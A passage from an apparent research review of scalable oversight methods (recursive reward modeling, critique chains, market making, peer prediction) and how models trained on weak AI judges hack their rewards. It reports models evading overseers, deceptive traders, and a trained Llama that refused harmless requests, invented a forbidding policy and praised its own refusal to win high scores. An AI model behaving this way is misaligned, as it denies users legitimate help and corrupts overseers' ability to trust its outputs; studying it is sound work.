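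Shared errors can help or hurt. If all five parts go wrong on the same papers, the verdict is right 80% of the time, compared with 33% if they go wrong independently. But shared errors remove the benefit of a majority vote, and an assistant won't catch the mistakes of the one below it if both have the same blind spots. Leike and colleagues allow all the agents to be copies of one model, which makes shared blind spots likely.

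Whether errors grow from level to level depends on how many errors each one causes at the next level. Suppose each level adds 2 percentage points of error. If it also passes on half the error from the level below, the total never reaches 4%. If it passes on one and a half times the error from below, the total exceeds 26% at the fifth level. If a verdict is right only when all five of its parts are, a small error rate in each part gives the verdict nearly five times that rate. The scheme then has to catch about four in five errors to stop them from growing.

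Leike and colleagues suggest using several agents together, or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) tests a related idea. Its training loop generates scoring rubrics, uses an adversary to look for ways to exploit them, and fixes the faults before a model trains on the rubrics. In the 9-billion-parameter setting, adding the adversary improved results by 2.7 points over the same kind of loop without one. This comparison does not measure the net benefit over plain feedback.

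Passing on only a conclusion may also keep some errors from spreading. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) notes that when a model finishes a subtask and discards its working, mistakes in that working cannot confuse the rest of the computation. But a wrong conclusion still gets through, and the judge no longer has the working that might have exposed it.

### Amplification on small, exact tasks

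No published experiment appears to have run the full scheme with small models, training assistants over several levels and comparing the final judgments with plain feedback. Recent work on recursive agents mostly measures how well they solve tasks. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), for example, agents that could delegate to copies of themselves completed 95% of one benchmark's tasks under a tight memory limit, compared with 24% for a single agent. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains agents to evaluate their own work, but this training relies on verified outcomes, which are unavailable for the tasks where people most need help.

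An older experiment, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), comes closer. The paper introduced iterated amplification, of which recursive reward modeling is a variant. An expert splits a question into smaller questions, copies of a model answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps the expert with harder questions. The model learns by imitation, whereas recursive reward modeling would train it with rewards.

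The experiment used five algorithmic tasks and a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A hand-written program took the expert's place. In one task, the model received a shuffling rule for up to 64 items and had to predict an item's position after up to 63 shuffles. To find the position after 32 shuffles, the program queried the item's position after 16, then queried where an item starting from that position would be after another 16. It could also look up the result of a single shuffle, which was always correct.

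At the start of training, the model answered at random. Christiano and colleagues describe the expert at this stage as effectively working alone. The model's useless answers do no harm if the expert ignores them. The program that acted as the expert had some protection against bad answers, because it could return a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent. On the shuffling task, the program needed no help with two or three shuffles, so the model could learn those first and build on them.

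Errors accumulated, but slowly. At each level, the program and model together were slightly less accurate than the model alone had been one level down, because they needed several correct answers from it. Accuracy could have fallen much faster. If each question needs two correct answers from the level below, and nothing corrects mistakes, 95% accuracy at the first level becomes 44% at the fifth.

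The final models did about as well as models trained on the correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. This is a demanding comparison, but it doesn't show how the method compares with plain feedback. The closest thing to an unaided baseline is the program working by itself, which could handle only two or three shuffles. Christiano and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the model, and their program always split the question correctly, which a person might not do.

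### Summarizing a book in pieces

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to work that people find hard to judge. Labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book, so rating summaries of whole books would have been very slow. The researchers instead split each book into about 200 passages. A model summarized the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. At each level, labelers wrote example summaries and chose the better of two model-written ones. Above the lowest level, they worked from the model's earlier summaries rather than the book.

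Wu and colleagues tested GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. On a public set of books, the smaller model scored 36.8 and the larger 41.5 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The larger model also gained more from training on the labelers' choices than from imitating their examples alone. These scores do not show whether the smaller model's errors grew faster from level to level, because it may have written worse summaries at every level.

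People who had read the books gave over 5% of the best large model's summaries a score of six out of seven, but on average its summaries were much worse than human-written ones. Scores for whole books were also well below scores for the individual steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to errors accumulating from one step to the next.

One passage of *Pride and Prejudice* shows how an error could enter the training. A character is asked for her hand for a dance, but the model saw only a short extract and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues had told labelers to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, so a labeler at the next level would have to accept the proposal as fact and might mark down a summary that left it out. The researchers think letting labelers consult the book might have helped, but the models could take in too little text, and the change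 would have made the labelers' task harder.

Labelers also agreed with each other less often when they worked from less coherent summaries, which made their ratings less reliable. This may be one reason training on all levels worked no better than training on the first small branch of each book. The last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it, though Wu and colleagues could not rule out a bug or chance.

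Wu and colleagues did not test whether labelers who relied on the summaries chose the better summary more or less often than unaided labelers who had read the book. Their experiment shows that errors can build up in the assistants' work, but not that the resulting judgments were worse than those from plain feedback.

### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) make a direct comparison with unaided people in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They propose that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer, and that each further level is easier still. In their procedure, a model writes two answers to a multiple-choice question, then two critiques comparing the answers, then two critiques of those critiques. A person reads everything up to a given level and picks an answer.

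The assistants were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The table shows how often people correctly answered school mathematics and English reading questions.

| What the person saw | Maths, 7B | Maths, 72B | English, 7B | English, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 43.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Two answers | 53.1% | 68.8% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| Answers and critiques | 56.3% | 70.3% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
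| Answers, critiques and critiques of critiques | 54.7% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Even the small model clearly helped overall, by 9 to 13 points on mathematics and 25 to 33 on English. Most of the gain came from seeing the model's answers. The extra levels sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, but the percentages are consistent with 64 verdicts per cell, so a single verdict changes the percentage by 1.6 points. There is no sign that errors grew much over three levels.

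However, the small model's first answers were right 46.1% of the time on mathematics and 52.3% on English, both above the unaided human scores. The experiment therefore does not test an assistant that is less accurate than its judge.

People also did well as critics. On easier mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66.3% for first answers to 93.8% after three levels of critique. A majority vote among people who answered independently, with about the same total effort, reached 85.9%. Pooling several opinions could therefore explain much of the gain, but not all of it.

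Small models were much less successful at every level of the chain. Wen and colleagues had Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (14 billion) criticise their own answers, and in most cases the critiques were no more accurate than the answers. The critiques did better on hard questions, where Gemma's accuracy in mathematics rose from 22.8% to 27.3% over three levels. But the researchers had picked these questions because the first answers were often wrong, so part of this improvement could be due to chance.

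On the hard questions, each model's accuracy depended heavily on whether the two inputs were right, as the table shows.

| Two inputs from the level below | Gemma, level 1 | Gemma, level 3 | Qwen, level 1 | Qwen, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 92.8% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 51.1% | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

A critic that picked one of its two inputs at random would score 100% when both were correct, 50% when one was, and 0% when neither was. Qwen came close to these scores at every level, and Gemma did by the third. In a chain of such critics, the error rate would on average stay the same from level to level. But the errors would become harder to see, because once both inputs give the same wrong answer, every later level passes it on. A person looking at the top of the chain might mistake that agreement for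 several independent checks.

### Chains of overseers

Honest mistakes are easier to contain than deliberate deception. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each new model tried to defeat the one overseeing it. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. The chain succeeds only if oversight succeeds at every step.

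The researchers had language models of different abilities play four games between an overseer and an opponent, including debate and finding hidden faults in code. They gave each model Elo ratings for its skill in both roles and related these to its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. If the opponent's rating in a game exceeds the overseer's by D points, the overseer wins with probability

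1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

For a whole chain, they multiplied the probabilities of the individual links.

When the first overseer and the final model were 400 points apart in general ability, the estimated chance of success ranged from 9.4% to 51.7%, depending on the game. The highest figure was for debate, where a judge choosing at random would succeed half the time. Success generally fell as the gap grew, even with the best number of links.

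Adding links to a chain of overseers narrows the ability gap at each link but adds more steps that can fail. Suppose game ratings rise point for point with general ability and the overseer has no advantage over an opponent of equal ability. One link across a 400-point gap succeeds 9.1% of the time, while two 200-point links both succeed 5.8% of the time. If overseers instead have a 400-point advantage over equally able opponents, one link succeeds 50% of the time, two both succeed 58%, and all three in a three-link chain succeed 56%. A chain therefore helps only when the task favours the overseer, and even then extra links eventually lower the chance of success.

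These estimates are extrapolated from single games, and Engels and colleagues did not run a chain. They had no unaided judge for comparison, and their opponents were told to evade oversight. The estimates suggest that stacking weak overseers does not make them reliable, but they do not measure how an honest assistant's mistakes would affect a person's judgment.

### Stopping before the errors spread

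Recursive reward modeling could fail gracefully because developers can add one level at a time. Before using A2 to help rate A3's papers, they could have people rate papers with known faults, with and without A2's reviews, and compare the ratings. If the reviews did not help, the developers could stop there and use plain feedback for anything harder. They would then do as well on the harder tasks as they would have with plain feedback alone.

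Both training experiments moved up in stages of this kind, but with weaker tests. Wu and colleagues moved to higher levels when they judged the lower summaries "good enough". Christiano and colleagues made the problems larger once the model could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. But the expert program had produced those answers with the model's help, so a model could have passed by reproducing its own earlier mistakes.

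Comparing the scheme with plain feedback also gets harder at higher levels. Rating a book summary unaided would take a labeler more than a day's work. An unaided judge may do poorly on such tasks, which lowers the standard the scheme has to meet, but not by much. In the five-part example, each part must still be more than 87% accurate for the scheme to beat a judge who is only guessing.

Recursive reward modeling could do harm if the developers stop too late. A poor debater spoils the debates it takes part in, but a poor assistant also helps to train its successor. If A2 often overlooks a certain kind of fault, A3 can earn high rewards for papers that contain it, and training may make the fault more common. An assistant built on A3 may then inherit the problem. Removing A2 at that point would not correct what A3 had learned. The developers would have to go back to the last assistant whose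 help they had tested against known answers and retrain everything that came after it.

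## What do market-style schemes do when the traders are weak?

Market making trains one model to forecast what a person will conclude and another to make arguments that shift the forecast, so the result depends on the forecaster, the arguments and the person who weighs them. Unlike recursive reward modeling, which can pass one assistant's blind spots on to the next, market making has no chain of assistants.

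### How the forecast settles

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger starts with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bridge design is safe. One model, the predictor, estimates the probability that a person will say yes at the end, and begins at 0.7. Another model, the arguer, writes whatever it expects to move that estimate furthest, in either direction. It points out that the main load calculation leaves out wind, and the estimate drops to 0.3. It then points out that an appendix covers wind, and the estimate rises to 0.9. The exchange stops when the estimate settles or after a set number of rounds. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, say 0.9.

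Let p_t be the prediction at step t and p* the person's final probability. The predictor's loss at each step is

−p* log p_t − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_t),

which is smallest when p_t equals p*. The arguer's reward is the distance it moved the prediction, |p_(t+1) − p_t|, so it earned 0.4 for the first argument and 0.6 for the second. The predictor pays for its estimates of 0.7 and 0.3, and with enough training it should say 0.9 from the start. Mentioning the wind then earns the arguer nothing. After training, the developers use the predictor alone.

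Hubinger compares the arguer to a trader who can influence the event being bet on. Such a trader profits from any action that changes the odds, so a stable price suggests that no such action is left. The comparison requires both models to care only about the current step. An arguer that planned ahead could earn more by giving out its information in small pieces.

### A weak arguer, a weak predictor and a persuadable person

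If the arguer is too weak to change the person's mind, the person's final view is the same as their unaided view. A good predictor then forecasts that unaided view, so the scheme does no better or worse than plain feedback.

A half-competent arguer can do more damage than a useless one. In the bridge example, suppose the arguer finds the objection about wind but not the appendix that answers it. The exchange settles at 0.3, and a person who would have leaned towards the right answer without help now leans towards the wrong one. The arguer is rewarded for moving the person's judgement in either direction, so only the prospect of a rebuttal discourages a misleading argument, and this arguer can't produce the rebuttal.

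A weak predictor mispredicts the person's view. In an invented example, a person is right 70% of the time alone and 80% after hearing the arguments, and the predictor's errors are independent of the person's. If the predictor matches the person's final yes or no with probability m, it is right with probability 0.8m + 0.2(1 − m), which beats the unaided person only if m is above 83%. If the arguments add nothing, a predictor that matches the person 90% of the time is right on 66% of questions, four points below plain feedback from the person alone. Reward models trained on plain feedback also mispredict people's judgments, so this loss is not unique to market making.

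The predictor also determines when the exchange ends, because the exchange stops once its forecast settles. If the predictor is too weak to follow the arguments, its forecast may barely change, and the exchange can end before the person hears anything useful.

A persuadable person can settle on a wrong answer. Hubinger accepts that false arguments might convince people more than true ones, and this is a realistic worry because judges readily accept plausible explanations. One commenter imagined an arguer whose first message persuades the person to stop reading. Nothing written afterwards could change the person's view, so the forecast would be perfectly stable.

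The main protection against lies in Hubinger's scheme is cross-examination. The arguer can question an earlier copy of itself or inspect that copy's internal workings, and it earns a reward if exposing a lie moves the forecast. This works only if the arguer is better at catching lies than at telling them.

### Objections and replies

The first objection was that market making needs much longer transcripts than debate. The example was adding many numbers when the person can check only one small sum at a time. Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the predictor's forecasts. To establish the sum of 100 numbers, it would quote the predictor's totals for the first 50 and the last 50, and the person would only have to add the two. If the predictor is right about every smaller set, the arguer can change a wrong total only by presenting the right one.

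The commenter answered that this requires the person to trust outputs they can't verify. An arguer might defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend "2 + 5 = 8" by citing the predictor's answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Another participant thought training would avoid such circular arguments, because a half-trained predictor is more often right about simpler cases and its accuracy could spread from those to harder ones. The commenter agreed for arithmetic but doubted that most questions have an obvious simpler case.

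A later remark in the discussion is more relevant to weak models. If the predictor is right only some of the time, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the chain grows with the size of the problem, and the correct answer may not earn the best score. For example, if the predictor is right about each half 90% of the time, independently, it gets both halves right only 81% of the time, so the person can add the halves correctly and still confirm a wrong total.

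The second objection was that the forecast might never settle on the truth. Suppose the person must say how many of a very large number of flipped coins came up heads, but can look at only one coin at a time. The person counts the heads they have seen and assumes that half of the other coins are heads. If the predictor always forecasts the true total, the arguer earns nothing, so the arguer does better by revealing coins at random. The predictor then can't know which coins the person will see, and each one moves the forecast by about half a head.

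Hubinger replied that an arguer with the right kind of short-sightedness would take the predictor as it is and ignore how the arguer's own habits had shaped the predictor's training. The commenter asked how anyone would train such an arguer. Hubinger suggested rewarding single steps and adding checks on the model's reasoning, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether this would work.

Another reader asked about questions that take a person far longer to settle than any in training, such as whether liberal democracy is a good idea, if put to an educated person in 1690. If the exchange stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to forecast an opinion that may still be close to arbitrary. Hubinger preferred to wait for the forecast to settle, but could not say how the predictor would handle such questions.

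### Two copies of one model

The first broad experiment came five years later, in *From Competition to Coordination*. The paper presents its method as a market with several traders, but the experiment used two copies of the same model, with no buying or selling. One copy, the market maker, gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The other, the trader, wrote one sentence meant to move that probability as far as possible, and was instructed not to make up information. The market maker then judged again, taking the trader's earlier arguments as input. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

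The researchers did not train the models for these roles, and the market maker estimated the answer to each question rather than a person's final opinion. Its first answer serves as the plain-feedback baseline, and the gain is the accuracy of its last answer minus that of its first. The questions, each with two possible answers, came from five sets: TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; Scruples, on everyday moral dilemmas; CommonsenseQA 2.0; and the commonsense and justice parts of ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. The table shows the gains in percentage points for most of the models.

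| Model | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA | ETHICS commonsense | ETHICS justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | −1.5 | −1.1 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Qwen 1.7B | +5.6 | +2.5 | +7.7 | +6.1 | +6.2 |
| Qwen 4B | +7.2 | +6.3 | +10.4 | +9.4 | +19.0 |
| Qwen 8B | +13.7 | +12.0 | +14.7 | +11.3 | +18.2 |
| Qwen 14B | +7.7 | +3.9 | +6.9 | +2.8 | +20.1 |
| Qwen 32B | +4.2 | +5.8 | +0.2 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
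| Qwen 235B | +5.7 | +13.0 | +6.2 | +6.9 | +0.4 |
| Llama 1B | +1.1 | +1.5 | −0.7 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3B | +2.6 | −1.6 | +1.7 | +9.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama 8B | −0.6 | +0.3 | +1.3 | −3.5 | +0.4 |
| Llama 70B | +17.0 | +4.3 | +1.2 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | −0.9 | +1.1 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.6 |

In the Qwen family, gains rise from almost nothing at 0.6 billion parameters to between 11 and 18 points at 8 billion, and are smaller for most of the larger models. The researchers suggest that mid-sized models can follow the arguments but are still unsure enough to benefit from them, while larger ones start out more accurate and have less room to improve. The paper gives no starting accuracies, so readers can't check the explanation for the larger models.

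The Llama models don't follow the same curve. Their average gain on TruthfulQA is 5 points, but only 1 without the 70-billion-parameter model. Size alone doesn't determine whether the scheme helps, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama gained almost nothing and the Qwen model of that size gained the most overall.

The weakest models' results look close to graceful failure. Of the 20 results for Qwen 0.6B and the three smaller Llama models, nine are losses, most of them under two points. Qwen 0.6B's five results average almost exactly zero. The paper gives no margins of error, so some of the losses may be due to chance. The models that consistently lost accuracy were stronger ones, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which each did worse on four of the five sets.

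The same model played both trader and market maker, so the experiment can't separate the effects of a weak trader from those of a weak market maker. It also didn't test the pairing that matters most for oversight, a trader much stronger than the market maker it is trying to influence. The experiment included no hostile traders or human participants.

The researchers also did not control for extra computation. The market maker could answer up to ten times, and they compared its last answer only with its first. A fairer comparison would let the model reconsider just as often without a trader, or take a majority vote over several independent answers. Some of the gain for the Qwen models might come from the additional reasoning.

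The paper also claims an advantage of up to 8% over debate but includes no debate results. According to its own conclusion, debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations.

### A market of copies

Several of the same researchers then built a market with actual trades. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B $100 each and had them bet on TruthfulQA questions with two possible answers. An automated market maker set the prices. If traders hold q₁ shares in the first answer and q₂ in the second, the price of the first is

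exp(q₁/100) / (exp(q₁/100) + exp(q₂/100)).

A trader bought an answer only when its confidence in that answer exceeded the price, and each purchase raised the price. Each question had three rounds of trading, and traders carried their winnings over to later questions.

One copy answering alone was right 70.2% of the time. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, and the differences from a single copy were within the margins of error. The copies mostly failed on the same questions, so their trades added little information. The average correlation ρ between two traders' errors was about 0.70. The researchers estimate how many independent forecasters a group of N traders is worth with the formula

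N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.70, ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies cannot raise that above 1.43 (1/0.70). Mixing two model families lowered the correlation to about 0.40, which makes ten traders equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

Part of the correlation comes from training models to give the answers people prefer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 and accuracy from 64.4% to 66.7%. It can therefore make a group of traders less useful even when each trader becomes slightly more accurate.

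When all the traders are honest, their shared errors use up the developer's computing time but reduce accuracy only a little. Hostile traders do more harm. Begin and colleagues instructed some copies to bet against the truth, and compared the market with a group debate in which the ten models exchanged arguments instead of trading.

| Hostile models out of ten | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
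|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market when at most half of the models were hostile, and worse when more than half were. But with five or more hostile traders, the market was about ten percentage points less accurate than one honest copy of the model answering alone. With nine hostile traders, the market's accuracy rose to 75.2% when those traders followed a rule not to trade against a strong honest consensus. This protection depends on the hostile traders following the rule, which they need not do.

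Begin and colleagues also ran one of the controls missing from the earlier experiment. When a single copy of the model criticised and revised its own answers for three rounds, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. More rounds alone don't help this model, but they did not run this control on the Qwen models, which had the largest gains.

### Traders who each hold part of the answer

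Markets are more useful when each trader knows something the others don't. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) gave three models private clues that together determined whether a company's profits would exceed a target. Each clue showed whether sales in one country had passed a threshold. The models traded in turn and had to infer one another's clues from the price.

In the easy version, the answer is yes if at least two of the three clues are yes. In this case, all three are. The first trader sees a yes, calculates a 0.75 probability that the answer is yes, and moves the price there. The second trader infers from this price that the first saw a yes, combines that with its own yes, and moves the price to 1. In the medium and hard versions, the answer is yes only if all three clues are yes. The third trader's clue is no in the medium version, so that trader can tell from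 it alone that the answer is no. In the hard version, all three clues are yes.

In the very hard version, each trader sees the other two traders' clues but not its own, and the answer is yes only if exactly two clues are yes. All three clues are yes, so the right answer is no. Each trader sees two yeses and puts the probability of a yes answer at 0.5. If the first two traders reason perfectly and leave the price at 0.5, the third can work out from the unchanged price that its own clue must also be yes. The models could describe this well-known puzzle when asked, but Galanis found no sign that they recognised it while trading.

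Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma to Gemini 3 Flash. In the median easy or medium market, the final price implied a probability of almost 1 for the right answer. That probability fell to 0.73 in the median hard market and 0.5 in the median very hard one. Allowing comments or longer trading made no clear difference.

The table compares the average squared error of the final market prices with the squared error of the odds a trader would give if it worked them out correctly from its own clues. Lower is better. The single-trader baseline is calculated because Galanis did not ask the traders to answer alone. The April column covers 576 later markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

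| Version | Lone trader with correct odds | January markets | April markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 0.06 for two traders, 0 for the third | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Hard | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Very hard | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

On average, the January markets did worse than a lone trader with correct odds in every version except the hard one. The hard version was an exception partly because Galanis used a single outcome per version, and each trader would consider the outcome used in the hard version unlikely. The comparison also favors the lone trader, since a weak model might get its own odds wrong.

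A minority of very bad markets caused much of the damage. In the medium version, where the typical market was almost perfect, 15% of the January markets ended up confidently wrong. Teams of more capable models had fewer of these extreme failures, although their typical market was no better.

In the very hard version, 30% of the January markets were confidently wrong and only 19% came close to the right answer. With the stronger April models, 10% were confidently wrong, 17% came close, and 66% ended near 0.5. The April models solved the problem no more often, but their failures were safer. A developer can recognise a price near 0.5 as uninformative and fall back on plain feedback, but can't tell from a confident price that it is wrong.

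### Scoring answers without knowing the truth

Galanis could pay traders according to the true answer, which a developer doesn't have on the tasks that most need oversight. Peer prediction, a method from economics, rewards people for answers that help predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer a question. Another model, called the expert even when it is the weakest one involved, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model scores

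log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer).

If reading an answer raises the expert's probability for another answer from 0.2 to 0.4, the first answer scores log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability falls to 0.1, the score is −0.69. The method repeats this for every pair of answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, and the highest-scoring one, if all the models share the same background beliefs. If their beliefs differ, the result holds approximately for large and varied groups.

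In peer prediction, the expert doesn't have to know which answer is right, so it can be very weak. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers that scored high under peer prediction to those that scored low. With a 0.135-billion-parameter expert, the retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, more than training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's direct ratings did. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest models from deceptive ones 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

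Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the case alone depends on testimony, so honest and misleading witnesses have very different effects, whereas a juror who can work it out gains little from a witness. If this is right, peer prediction should get worse as the expert improves, and it did when they measured how well scores tracked correctness. The table shows the correlations (higher is better).

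| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

If direct judging counts as plain feedback, peer prediction improves on it with the three smallest models and does worse with the three largest. Peer prediction therefore does harm when the supervisor is too strong for it, whereas the other schemes mostly do harm when their models are too weak. The best scores in the table come from having the 7-billion-parameter model judge directly. The models under evaluation had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the larger experts were about as capable as the models they scored.

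Peer prediction also depends on which other models are answering. When two or three of four models were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the deceptive ones higher scores. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert resisted deception better, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

Honest models that share a misconception might cause a similar problem, because an answer that repeats the misconception could predict the other answers better than the truth does. Across subject areas, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' background beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics. Shared misconceptions could also be a cause, and they are hard to rule out because Begin and colleagues found strongly correlated errors among copies of one model.

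## What happens when a model is trained on a weak judge's verdicts?

Most of the experiments so far measured how often verdicts were right on a fixed set of answers. Developers mostly want to use verdicts as training rewards, and training changes the answers. A model in training tries many answers and repeats the ones that earn rewards, including those the judge rewarded by mistake. As a made-up example, suppose a judge errs on only one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 5% of a model's output. In a test before training, the judge is right 95% of the time. But these wrong answers always earn the reward, so training makes them more common. Once they make up half the output, the judge is right only half the time.

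Reward hacking also affects training on a judge's unaided verdicts. When the judge is a model, researchers call training on its verdicts reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model trained this way may improve for a while and then get worse. The net benefit of an oversight scheme here is the accuracy of a model trained with the scheme minus that of a baseline model trained for equally long on the judge's unaided verdicts. Because the baseline's accuracy changes during training, the net benefit can depend on when training stops.

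### How plain AI feedback goes wrong

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answer school maths problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The rise came from a change in the answers, since a copy of the original model that was kept fixed also accepted more of the wrong ones (65% at first and 89% later, in a smaller sample).

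Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose, by requiring a short format that left little room for reasoning. If A is the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of right answers it rejects, the judge overstates the model's accuracy by

(1 − A)f − Am.

The overstatement can never exceed the share of answers the model gets wrong, so a model that is usually right has little to gain from fooling the judge. When the model could reason at length and started with 84% of its answers right, the overstatement was only 9 percentage points. Plain feedback is therefore most at risk on hard tasks, where the model makes the most mistakes.

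The judge in this experiment could solve 93% of the problems itself, but it did not use that ability when it was shown an answer. Even when told to recompute the solution, it accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted about 1%. This remedy requires a judge that can do the task. In a test on programming problems, writing a solution first made an 8-billion-parameter judge harder to fool but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge easier to fool, because most of the small judge's own solutions were wrong.

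Larger judges delay reward hacking but do not prevent it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used scores from a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality for open-ended requests. The researchers trained smaller judges to imitate those scores, then trained other models to score well with the judges. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, every model eventually hacked its reward, and the judge's scores kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell. With larger judges of this kind, up to 14 billion parameters, the hacking began later and gpt-oss-120b's scores peaked higher.

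One-off tests of agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict which judges would train models to earn high scores from it. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 for agreement, where 100 is perfect, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Yet the models trained on the smaller judge's verdicts earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of these, a Llama model, and found that it refused harmless requests, invented a policy forbidding them, and added a note praising the refusal. This fooled gpt-oss-120b as well as the judge used in training. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred the Llama model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

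### Is it the judge's ability or the gap?

A weak judge might be easy to exploit because it is weak in itself, or because it is weaker than the model being trained. The distinction matters to developers because, if the gap is the cause, a judge that is good enough for today's model would be inadequate for the next one. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) tried to separate the two explanations by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, using eight frozen judges in 12 combinations.

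Wang measured how badly the model fooled the judge by

(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted before training and F the share it accepts now. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 27% of the 0.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers at first and 86% later, so the model fooled it on about 0.8 of the wrong answers it would once have rejected. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which started with 33% accuracy. The second column is the chance that the judge gave a random right answer a higher score than a random wrong one before training, where 0.5 is guessing.

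| Judge | Telling right from wrong at the start | Training steps until half fooled | Fooled share, steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 39 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 25 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 44 | 0.67 | 30% |
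| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | Not reached in 3 of 4 runs | 0.37 | 33% |

In both comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the judge that was further ahead of its model was half-fooled sooner. If the gap determined how quickly a model fools its judge, the opposite should have happened. In one comparison, the 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the small model than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger model, but the small model half-fooled its judge in about 26 steps, while the larger model took about 90. In the other, the judge with the bigger lead was half-fooled after 19 steps and the one with the smaller lead after 37.

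The judge's ability also better predicted how badly the model eventually fooled it, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations, but 12 are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges much less capable than the model in training, which is the case scalable oversight is meant for.

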